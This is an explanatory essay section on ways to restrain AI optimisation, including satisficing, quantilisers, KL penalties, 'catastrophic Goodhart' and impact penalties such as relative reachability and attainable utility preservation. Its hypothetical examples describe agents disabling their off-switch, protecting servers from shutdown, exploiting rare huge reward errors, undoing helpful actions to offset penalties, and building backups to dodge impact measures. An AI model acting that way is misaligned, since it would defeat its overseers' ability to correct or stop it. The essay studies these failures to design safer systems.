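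Doubling the attainable improvement therefore requires raising the amount of data to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The system needs only more computing time to keep optimising, so its search can easily grow faster than the information people give it. Aouad and colleagues advise letting $K$ grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. Their bound limits the benefit of further search but doesn't establish how much harm it does. On the harm, they cite *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In that paper's model, an agent that optimises over a large enough range of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability.

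### Settling for good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose score reaches a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word for the way people make most decisions, such as taking the first flat that is affordable and close enough to work. People who satisfice rarely do anything drastic, but they choose only from plans that occur to people.

A satisficing program, like Bostrom's system that stops at 95% certainty, treats all plans that pass its threshold as equally good, so its choice depends on how it searches. If it draws plans at random until one passes, the chance of getting a drastic plan depends heavily on the threshold. With the drastic plans described above, about 0.7% of passing plans are drastic at a threshold of 3, but about 97% are at a threshold of 5, because hardly any ordinary plans score that high. If the program finds an acceptable plan by computing the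 best one, it is an outcome optimiser in practice. It might also write and run a second program that maximises the score, since that would reach the threshold too.

So satisficing protects people when they ask for something that ordinary plans often achieve. It gives much less protection to people who want a remarkable result, and those are the people most likely to use a powerful system.

Capping the score doesn't reduce the search, as in the broom example, but limiting planning time reduces the number of plans a system can compare. If it considers a thousand plans instead of a million, the chance that it finds a drastic one falls from near certainty to about 1%, and the expected score of the best ordinary plan falls from 4.86 to 3.24. The limit has to be enforced in the world, not just written into the objective. A system that can rent a server or ask another AI system for ideas has more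 planning time than its designer allowed.

Limits on money, energy or materials rule out plans that need a lot of them, as long as the system can't take more from others. A short horizon rules out plans that spend years gathering resources before they pay off. But a short horizon wouldn't solve the problem of the chemical plant's corroding drums, and would let the program ignore even more of the harm.

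*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that researchers should look for designs with no utility function, not even an approximate one. This removes the quantity that an optimiser would push to its extreme. A designer still has to say which outcomes are acceptable, and it is still difficult to include everything important in that description.

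### Quantilisers

Imitating people avoids most of these problems, but a perfect imitator achieves only what people achieve. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a compromise, the *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, explains the need for it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a *trusted distribution*, which gives each action $a$ a probability $\gamma(a)$. This might be the probability that a competent human trader would make a particular trade. The quantiliser ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution. As $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser, restricted to actions that the trusted distribution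 includes.

Keeping a fraction $q$ of the distribution and scaling it back up to a total of 1 multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantiliser takes action $a$, and $c(a) \ge 0$ is the action's hidden cost, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

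A quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of drawing an action from the trusted distribution. If a human action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ causes one with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The designer needs to know only that people seldom cause the disaster, not what it is, so this is one of the few remedies that cover omitted variables nobody has thought of.

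If scores follow a bell curve, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean of the trusted distribution, compared with 4.86 for the best of a million plans. But its chance of choosing a drastic plan is about 0.1%, while the best of a million is almost certain to be drastic. Like the quantiliser, taking the best of a hundred plans multiplies the probability of any action by at most a hundred, but its average score is slightly lower, at 2.51.

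The inequality limits success as well as harm. If people solve a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ solves it at most once in 1,000. A quantiliser is therefore very unlikely to do something people almost never manage unless $q$ is tiny, and a tiny $q$ makes the guarantee against harm very weak.

Quantilisation limits risk even less well on long tasks. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately can make a sequence of ten steps up to $100^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, even though each step looks fairly normal. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. Risk also accumulates across tasks. At the maximum risk of one in 10,000 per task, a disaster would be more likely than not over 10,000 tasks, whereas people doing the same tasks would have about a 1% chance of causing one.

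The guarantee also holds only if an action does the same harm whoever takes it. One trader selling a share is harmless, but a million copies of a quantiliser selling the same stock in the same minute might cause the crash the method was supposed to prevent.

Quantilisation also has practical problems. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) applies it to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but leaves open how an agent could adjust the cut-off by itself as it learns. A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls how to train a quantiliser an open problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisation among the decision rules it analyses, so randomness alone is no defence against power-seeking. The safety comes from the trusted distribution, and a distribution that treats every possible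 action as equally likely should not be trusted.

### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers of language models already use something that looks similar. In RLHF they often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original or *base* model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $U$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, unrelated to the $\beta$ in the over-optimisation curves. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the base model, and so within the range where the reward is accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect on quality as stopping training early, although they thought this might depend on their settings.

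Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it can fail completely. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. The sizes of gains and losses on financial markets are a familiar example.

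A model can raise its average reward by occasionally producing an output with an enormous reward error. Suppose errors have a heavy tail under the base model, with a $1/t^3$ chance of an error above $t$, and the new model raises that chance to $10/t$. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever the value of $t$. The last column shows how far the new model must move from the base model if the tail is light instead, with a chance of $e^{-t}$.

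| Size of error, $t$ | New chance of an error above $t$ | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can gain the same reward with almost no KL penalty by cheating more rarely and on a larger scale. By the last row it behaves like the base model 99,999 times in 100,000, so almost none of its extra reward comes from being more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but they mean only that utility is no better than the base model's. Their theorem doesn't cover what the rare outputs do, and if one of them is harmful, the KL penalty will barely discourage it.

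A quantiliser doesn't have this weakness. In the last row of the table, the model makes an event with a probability of $10^{-18}$ ten trillion times as likely. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could make it at most a hundred times as likely. The KL divergence is an average over everything the model does, so a huge increase in a tiny probability barely affects it, whereas a quantiliser limits the increase in each probability separately.

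Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes utility grow without limit. They examined two open-source reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in reward. That is reassuring, but they searched only a minute part of the space, and a reward that comes from events in the world, such as profit, may well have heavier tails. Capping such a reward would remove the problem, but a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

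They also say that training can have results other than the one their proof describes. Many policies score well under a heavy-tailed reward, and the details of training determine which one a system learns.

Later work has mainly examined the assumption that the error is independent of the utility. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the effect is weak with normally distributed errors and can be strong when the errors have a heavier tail than the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the goal and error to depend on each other. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the measure still raises the goal, whatever their correlation. The paper calls this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the measure becomes less informative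 among the top scorers.

That reassurance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the error varies more than the goal and is strongly negatively correlated with it, then under the same formula the goal falls as the measure rises. Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample with light tails, in which the measure is noisy for answers of near-average quality but perfectly accurate for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then come from mediocre answers with noisy scores, and strong optimisation brings average quality back to where it started.

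When the error and the goal are statistically dependent, heavy-tailed error can make optimisation lower the goal, not just cancel the benefit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 before optimisation. Among cases where the measure exceeds 100, it averages about 0.0001 for one choice of tail and about 0.000001 for a somewhat lighter one. The lighter tail gives the worse result, which is the opposite of what the earlier results would suggest. The link between error and goal therefore matters as much as how heavy the tails are, and developers can learn little about that link directly from reward models.

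Dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though other reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors may have features that people actively dislike. If so, the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Is the danger in the search or in the agent?

All these remedies restrict how a system chooses. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay in the form of a story, argues that even a system with no goals of its own can need restricting. The language model in the story has no wants, no memory and no ability to plan for more than a few seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas,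 prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

The script is a crude agent, though the model that wrote it did not have the goal of becoming one. The model was trained to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer. In the story's harmless ending, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. In the other ending, copies of the model find that their work is badly coordinated, write better programs to manage it, and become a swarm whose goal is paperclips. According to the essay, though, the code might just as easily crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. The story's main safeguard, a person reading the code before it runs, is now weaker because coding agents routinely run their own code, often before anyone has read it.

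*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, makes the argument more general by considering a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. The dialogue claims that most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, mostly in ways that people would object to, because human values are complicated and few plans respect them all. The list is dangerous even if no agent is choosing from it. A careful person could try to reject the bad plans, but might not recognise them and would have to read many before reaching a good one.

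A commenter who had debated the point with Yudkowsky replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument is plainly wrong for beating a grandmaster at chess, even though chess programs do search for effective plans. He thought it probably also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure in every case, something else must determine whether it holds for curing cancer.

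Others answered that chess isn't safe either. An arbitrarily powerful optimiser that cared only about beating the grandmaster might seize computers to check its moves, protect its servers against being switched off, or drug its opponent. The commenter accepted this, but thought safety depends instead on whether the first system able to do a useful task would have to be that kind of optimiser.

The two sides are partly describing different sets of options. A chess engine compares millions of positions a second, but all its plans consist of legal moves, so none of them is drastic, however many it searches. The optimiser that drugs the grandmaster searches through actions in the world. The danger therefore depends on which options the search covers. The reply about chess is right about search in general, and *Optimality is the tiger* is right that a system needs no desires to produce a dangerous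 plan.

So it matters how many useful tasks fit inside a closed domain. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that the most valuable ones don't. We can list the steps for baking a cake, but nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, so we have to describe the result and let the system deal with obstacles we couldn't predict. Rules about actions, such as always following a certain procedure, are hard to write for situations nobody has foreseen.

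This argument is convincing for a project as a whole but less so for its parts. A program can search through billions of molecules for one that binds to a protein, and its worst suggestion is a useless or poisonous molecule that a laboratory still has to make and test. Recruiting patients, raising money and negotiating with regulators are much harder to isolate from the outside world. A developer can keep people in charge of those parts, but progress will be slower.

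The claim that most effective plans are unfriendly also depends on how plans are weighted. It may be true if all possible plans count equally, but a language model starts from something much closer to the plans people write down, and most human plans for curing cancer involve grant applications and clinical trials. Training that rewards results can move a model away from that starting point, and the limits that protect a quantiliser then no longer apply.

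## Penalising changes to the world

Instead of limiting the search, a designer can change the objective by subtracting points from the score whenever the system changes the world. Researchers call this subtraction an *impact penalty*. It is meant to replace an impossibly long list of prohibitions, including ones nobody would have thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule of holding every omitted attribute fixed prevents the loss in their model but fails for things that change on their own, such as a growing tree, so the designer has to decide which changes should count.

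### From prohibitions to a price

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni took an early step in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They considered planning programs that carry out requests on a user's computer. Such a program might delete files the user needs when asked to free disk space. They let the user attach a condition called *dont-disturb* to a statement, such as "this file exists or has a backup on tape". If the statement is true at the start, no step of the plan may make it false. A weaker condition, *restore*, lets the program make the statement false temporarily, as long as it is true again by the end.

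These conditions are absolute, so the program has to reject any plan that violates one, however useful the plan is. Somebody also has to write a condition for everything that needs protecting. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to do without both the list and the absolute ban. Their system maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ measures how much the system changes the world, and $\mu$ is a weight. They want $u$ to have a maximum that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, and $R$ to have no maximum, so that no success can make up for an enormous impact.

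The designer of such a penalty has to choose the weight, a measure of deviation, and a *baseline*, which is the state of the world with which the penalty compares the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the system never came on. For their main measure, they would describe the world by millions or billions of varied readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the full set of readings in a possible world $w$, and $X$ means that the system is on, then

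$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

None of these readings needs to matter by itself. The hope is that a system can't take over the world without disturbing some of them. (This particular $R$ can't exceed 1, so a large weight has to do the work of an unlimited penalty.)

A penalty based on probabilities doesn't cover pure accidents. Suppose an AI system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and he then swings a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein count that as low impact, because many minor effects could have swung it.

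The weight on the impact penalty is hard to choose. A cautious designer might start with a weight so large that the system does nothing, then reduce it until the system does something useful. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0, a modest plan scores 0.9 with an impact of 1, and a drastic plan scores 1 with an impact of 100. The system then chooses the modest plan across a wide range of weights, from about 0.001 to 0.9. But suppose the measure is flawed, and gives the modest plan an impact of 10 and the drastic plan an impact of 11. As the designer lowers the weight, the system does nothing until the weight drops below 0.091, and then chooses the drastic plan. It does not choose the modest plan at any weight, because the drastic plan scores slightly more per unit of measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of such a jump, and conclude that gradually lowering the weight does not seem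 especially safe.

A penalty has one clear advantage over a ban. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with a suitable weight, the penalty can exceed the small gain from walking through a vase without exceeding the large reward for making an omelette.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The simplest baseline for the penalty is the state of the world when the system started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square. But the customer eating the dish would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so the penalty can give the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt, a behaviour the researchers call *interference*.

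The *inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing the actual world with the one that would exist now if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something that would otherwise happen. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off.

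Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step on which the world differs from the baseline, and it rescues the vase with 18 steps to go. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent loses 18 points if it keeps the vase safe. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, the world might match the baseline again after three steps. The agent has already collected its 50 points, so undoing the rescue leaves it 15 points better off, a problem called *offsetting*.

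The *stepwise inaction baseline* instead compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is then penalised once for taking the vase off, and would be penalised again for putting it back.

| Baseline | Total if the vase stays safe | Total if the agent puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start | 50 − 18 = 32 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Inaction on the last step | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

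An action can also have delayed effects. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The penalty therefore has to compare the predicted futures with and without the action.

Even with these predictions, the stepwise baseline can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the door of a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The penalty for opening the door includes the predicted loss of the vase. But once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline gives it one, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

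Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but here we want the agent to do it. The 2020 paper suggests keeping the inaction baseline and relying on the task's reward to distinguish the two cases. For example, if the agent with the conveyor belt earned 2.5 points for every step on which the vase was safe, instead of 50 points at once, the reward would exceed the 1-point penalty and the agent would leave the vase alone. I think that is reasonable, since the point of that task is to preserve the vase, but the designer has to notice that a one-off reward doesn't express that goal.

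Doing nothing can also be a poor reference point. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise penalty would then not apply to coffee spilt in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

### Measuring how much has changed

A designer could measure deviation by whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This treats every irreversible change alike, so an agent that has already broken one vase has nothing to lose by breaking ninety-nine more. *Relative reachability*, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, considers all the states that the agent could reach. If $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $S$ is the set of all $|S|$ states, then

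$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t; s) - \text{reach}(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

In a world without chance, $\text{reach}(x; y)$ is $\gamma^n$ if the agent needs $n$ steps to get from $x$ to $y$, and zero if it can never get there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes distant states count as less reachable. The measure is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

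The measure penalises a large breakage more than a small one, but not in proportion to the damage. Suppose a room contains a hundred vases, a state records only which vases are intact, and $\gamma$ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all hundred makes nearly every state unreachable, but the penalty is still less than 1, and the hundredth vase adds almost nothing to it.

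Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which it doesn't try to maximise. They serve only to measure what the agent could do if it wanted to. $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ is the most reward that the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, they define

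$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|, \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the actual task, $\lambda$ is the weight, and $\text{Scale}(s)$ is usually the sum of the auxiliary values after doing nothing. For example, suppose one auxiliary goal is to put flowers in the vase, worth 6 if the agent does nothing now, and another is to reach a far corner, worth 10. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 16, so with the paper's default weight of 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25 points. That is enough to stop it from taking a shortcut worth 0.01. With one auxiliary goal for each of a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking all of them at once would be a hundred times the penalty for breaking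 one.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Penalising gains discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that increase. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

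The 2020 paper instead rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could do other jobs next. The extra reward in state $s$ is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s) \sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be task $i$, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the most that the agent could get from that task starting in $s$. The factor $\beta$ is the weight, and $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then. Each future task is simply to reach some state, so if this takes $n$ steps, $V_i^*$ is $\gamma^n$.

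In this form, the reward leads to interference. The agent takes the sushi away from the customer because a future task might involve it. To prevent this, the corrected version gives credit only for what would also have been possible in the baseline. If a task takes $n$ steps from the actual state and $n'$ from the baseline state, the agent gets $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the agent gets no credit for saving it.

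Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance, this removes the incentive to interfere and gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The problem is harder when events are random. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let that happen when it would have happened anyway, and should not break the vase itself the other nine times. The penalty therefore has to compare each outcome with what would have happened on that occasion if the agent had not acted, which is hard to know outside a simulator.

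### From grid worlds to language models

Most tests of these ideas use grid worlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. Turner and colleagues used five, in which the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The experimenters record a penalty of 2 points for each failure, but the agent never observes it. In the table, "yes" means that the agent achieved the best outcome.

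| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

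Only the full version of AUP passed all five tests. It needed a perfect model of each world to predict delayed effects, and a version without one disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the same baseline and penalised gains, so the results show more about the effect of those two choices than about which measure is better.

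Each auxiliary reward function assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and in the crate world as few as five of these functions were enough. None had to resemble a rule against pushing the crate into the corner.

Earlier tests by Krakovna and colleagues also favoured the stepwise baseline. The researchers scored results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. On the conveyor belt with the vase, relative reachability with discounting and the inaction baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. A badly designed penalty can therefore be worse than none. But they chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, a score that isn't available outside an experiment.

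The 2020 experiments instead used the largest penalty weight that still let the agent do its task. In some of the new worlds, the agent had to collect coins, and it could reach them faster by pushing boxes out of its way into places from which they could never be moved. An agent with no penalty did this to both boxes in the smaller world and all three in the larger one. An agent using the exact version of the future-tasks method did it to neither box in the smaller world, but the method ran out of memory in the larger one. With a neural network approximating the method, the agent averaged 0.53 of these side effects in the smaller world and 1.04 in the larger one.

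*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much messier test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through this grid while the patterns around it keep changing. The levels are randomly generated and contain many things to damage, and a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has moved on.

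Learning random rewards for every possible view of such a grid would take far too much experience. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) therefore used AUP with a single auxiliary reward. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, with modest overhead. This matters because exact relative reachability has to compare every pair of states, which is impractical in a world of this size. SafeLife is still a game, though, and doing nothing in it is a clearly defined move.

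Overman and Bayati (2026) have since applied a similar penalty to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which people have labelled the ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored them for one concern, such as harm or honesty. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, as judged by separate calls to Sonnet. The penalty added up how far each Haiku copy's score for an action differed from its score for the baseline.

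The penalty's weight adjusted automatically during the game. With a target violation rate of 5%, each violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each step without one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 steps without a violation to cancel the increase from one. This pushes the long-run violation rate towards the target.

| Setting | Violation rate | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
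| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

These figures come from ten runs of 100 steps in one game, and the rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small gain at the 15% target is probably just noise. The agent more clearly did worse at the strictest target, 5%, where it lost most of its advantage over always playing safe.

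This experiment shows that the form of AUP can work with language models, but it doesn't test whether a penalty can protect things nobody mentioned, because Overman and Bayati told the small models which moral concerns to look for. They also say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, and one violation in twenty is too high a rate for disasters.

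### How a capable system could satisfy the penalty

In a grid world, offsetting breaks a vase. Arbital's *Low impact* considers the harm offsetting could do if a much more capable system had to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. A cure lowers the death rate, which is a large change from the baseline, so the system has a reason to kill about as many people as it saves.

A penalty that exempts everything that follows from the finished task is too permissive. Arbital gives the example of a system that uses self-replicating nanomachines to paint all cars pink. If the penalty exempts whatever the paint does afterwards, it also exempts the nanomachines eating bystanders.

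Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a narrower exemption for a system that gives stock market advice. The system recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its owners later announce that this stock did best. The penalty then compares the actual world with one in which a random pick was the best, which would happen one time in a thousand. The owners' profit no longer counts as impact, because they make it in both worlds, but it would still count as impact if the system seized control of the stock exchange. The exemption works only for results that people might have got by luck.

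A capable system could also try to stop the world from changing. If it cures cancer, people who learn of the cure will change their plans, so the system might alter its programmers to make them behave as if it had done nothing. In Arbital's most extreme case, it spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to the baseline. A stepwise baseline weakens the incentive to undo or suppress earlier effects, but it also removes the incentive to prevent harm from the agent's earlier actions, as in the example of the agent that left the door open.

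Chaotic systems cause the opposite problem. Because small disturbances grow in the atmosphere, almost any action eventually changes where every air molecule ends up. If the measure treats this as the maximum possible impact, every action gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them. Causing a hurricane on purpose then gets the same penalty as opening a window. If doing nothing is the only exception, the system either does nothing or acts as if it had no penalty, depending on the penalty's weight.

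Counting only the effects that the system can foresee would help, and Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities is a version of this. Arbital objects that this might also permit the system to release a poison, as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt. Testing might not reveal the fault, because a less capable system may have a crude model of the world in which its actions leave most things unaffected. The penalty would then work well until the system learned more physics.

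Armstrong also noticed a problem when two systems share a job and each would do all the work if the other failed. If either did nothing, its partner would take over and the world would be almost the same, so each has almost no measured impact, however much the two do together. Worse, a single system might build a backup for itself and avoid the penalty in the same way.

He and Levinstein also found a use for this blind spot. In their example, one AI system would calculate the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid, and another would calculate the vertical one. Each would be designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each system can give its correct coordinate and still count as having low impact. The method fails if the two systems can move around and see each other.

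Finally, a badly designed penalty can make improbable events dominate a system's decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky once saw a penalty proposed on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero in some imaginable universes. A system with that penalty would spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. Suppose events with a probability of $10^{-k}$ carry a penalty of $10^{2k}$. Their contribution to the expected penalty is $10^k$, so the rarer the event, the more it matters. To avoid this, the penalty has to grow more slowly than the probability shrinks. The simplest fix is to cap it, but a cap gives up Armstrong and Levinstein's protection against a system that accepts an enormous impact.

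### Does the penalty need to know what matters?

A general penalty is attractive because it seems to spare the designer from writing down what people value. The hope, described on Arbital, is that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. "Avoid bad side effects" has no such core, because what counts as "bad" depends on human values in all their complexity.

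AUP's random rewards are the best evidence for this hope. Turner and colleagues say they work because the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. A broken machine can't make any kind of widget, and a switched-off agent can't do anything. Protecting the ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals therefore tends to protect the ability to achieve the right one.

I find this less reassuring than it looks, because the designers of the grid worlds had already left out nearly everything that doesn't matter. Almost every object in them is a crate, a person, a vase or a switch. A real room also contains millions of specks of dust. If walking round the vase disturbs forty more specks than walking through it, and the measure counts the vase and each speck as one feature, then breaking the vase has the smaller measured impact. To correct this, someone has to give the vase more weight than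 dust in the measure.

The size of a side effect doesn't determine whether we would accept it. A cure for cancer makes patients notice that they are well, lowers hospitals' incomes and increases the world's population, all of which we would accept. If the system shut down a nuclear plant and radiation then leaked, far fewer people might be affected, but we would want the system to prevent the leak. Arbital expresses doubt that a generic measure can separate such cases, though it doesn't claim that this is impossible.

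I don't think anyone can define low impact without some idea of which changes matter, but doing so doesn't require a full account of human values. The definition has to include roughly how much vases matter, but not whether a vase would look better on the other shelf. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues propose first training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using what it learned as its auxiliary goals. Even a crude measure could be useful if, as Arbital proposes, the system listed the largest effects of its plan and asked a person which ones to allow.

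Turner and colleagues also defend the penalty in a way that doesn't depend on the size of changes. Designers will often get an objective wrong and correct it later, so the agent should keep its options open until then. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this into a *delayed specification game*. The agent knows how probable each possible objective is, but learns the true one only when a person reveals it. If the chance of this is $p$ at every step, the agent's best course until then is to maximise the discounted total of

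$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

Both averages are over the possible objectives $R$. The first is the reward the agent can expect in state $s$ now, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most it could achieve from there if $R$ were the true objective. Suppose one state is 0.01 higher than another on the first average and 0.5 lower on the second. It has the higher $R'$ only if $p$ is below about 0.02, which means an expected wait of more than about 51 steps for a correction. The agent therefore has a strong reason to keep its options open if it expects a correction soon, but no reason if it will never be corrected.

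This replaces the question of which changes matter with that of which objectives might turn out to be right. Turner and colleagues admit that the probability of each objective being right is also hard to specify, but they hope that existing penalties work reasonably well for a wide range of such probabilities. They tested AUP on 1,000 random objectives, revealing the true one after ten steps. In the world with the crate, the AUP agent beat an ordinary one on 78% of the objectives. In the world with the person, it did so on only 49%, but it still did better on average because it did much better on a minority of objectives. They don't know why the results differ between the two worlds.

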